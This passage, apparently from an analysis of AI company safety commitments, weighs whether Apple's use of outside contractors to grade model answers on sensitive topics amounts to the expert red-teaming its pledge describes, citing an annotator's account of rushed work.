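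The most useful part for assessing the pledge is Apple's confirmation to Politico that it uses "third-party vendors to evaluate" its models on set topics, including sensitive ones. The dates of the guidelines suggest that some of this work took place before the 2025 models came out, but it is unclear which models the contractors were grading.

This is outside evaluation, but it falls short of the expert red-teaming that the pledge describes. The graders follow Apple's instructions, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Apple chose them for knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. They may also have little time for difficult cases. *This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026), a first-person account by an annotator at an outsourcing firm in Spain that works for Apple, describes monotonous work under "impossible productivity targets". The account is about working conditions and does not report that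 graders missed any unsafe answers, but workers in a hurry are more likely to miss them.
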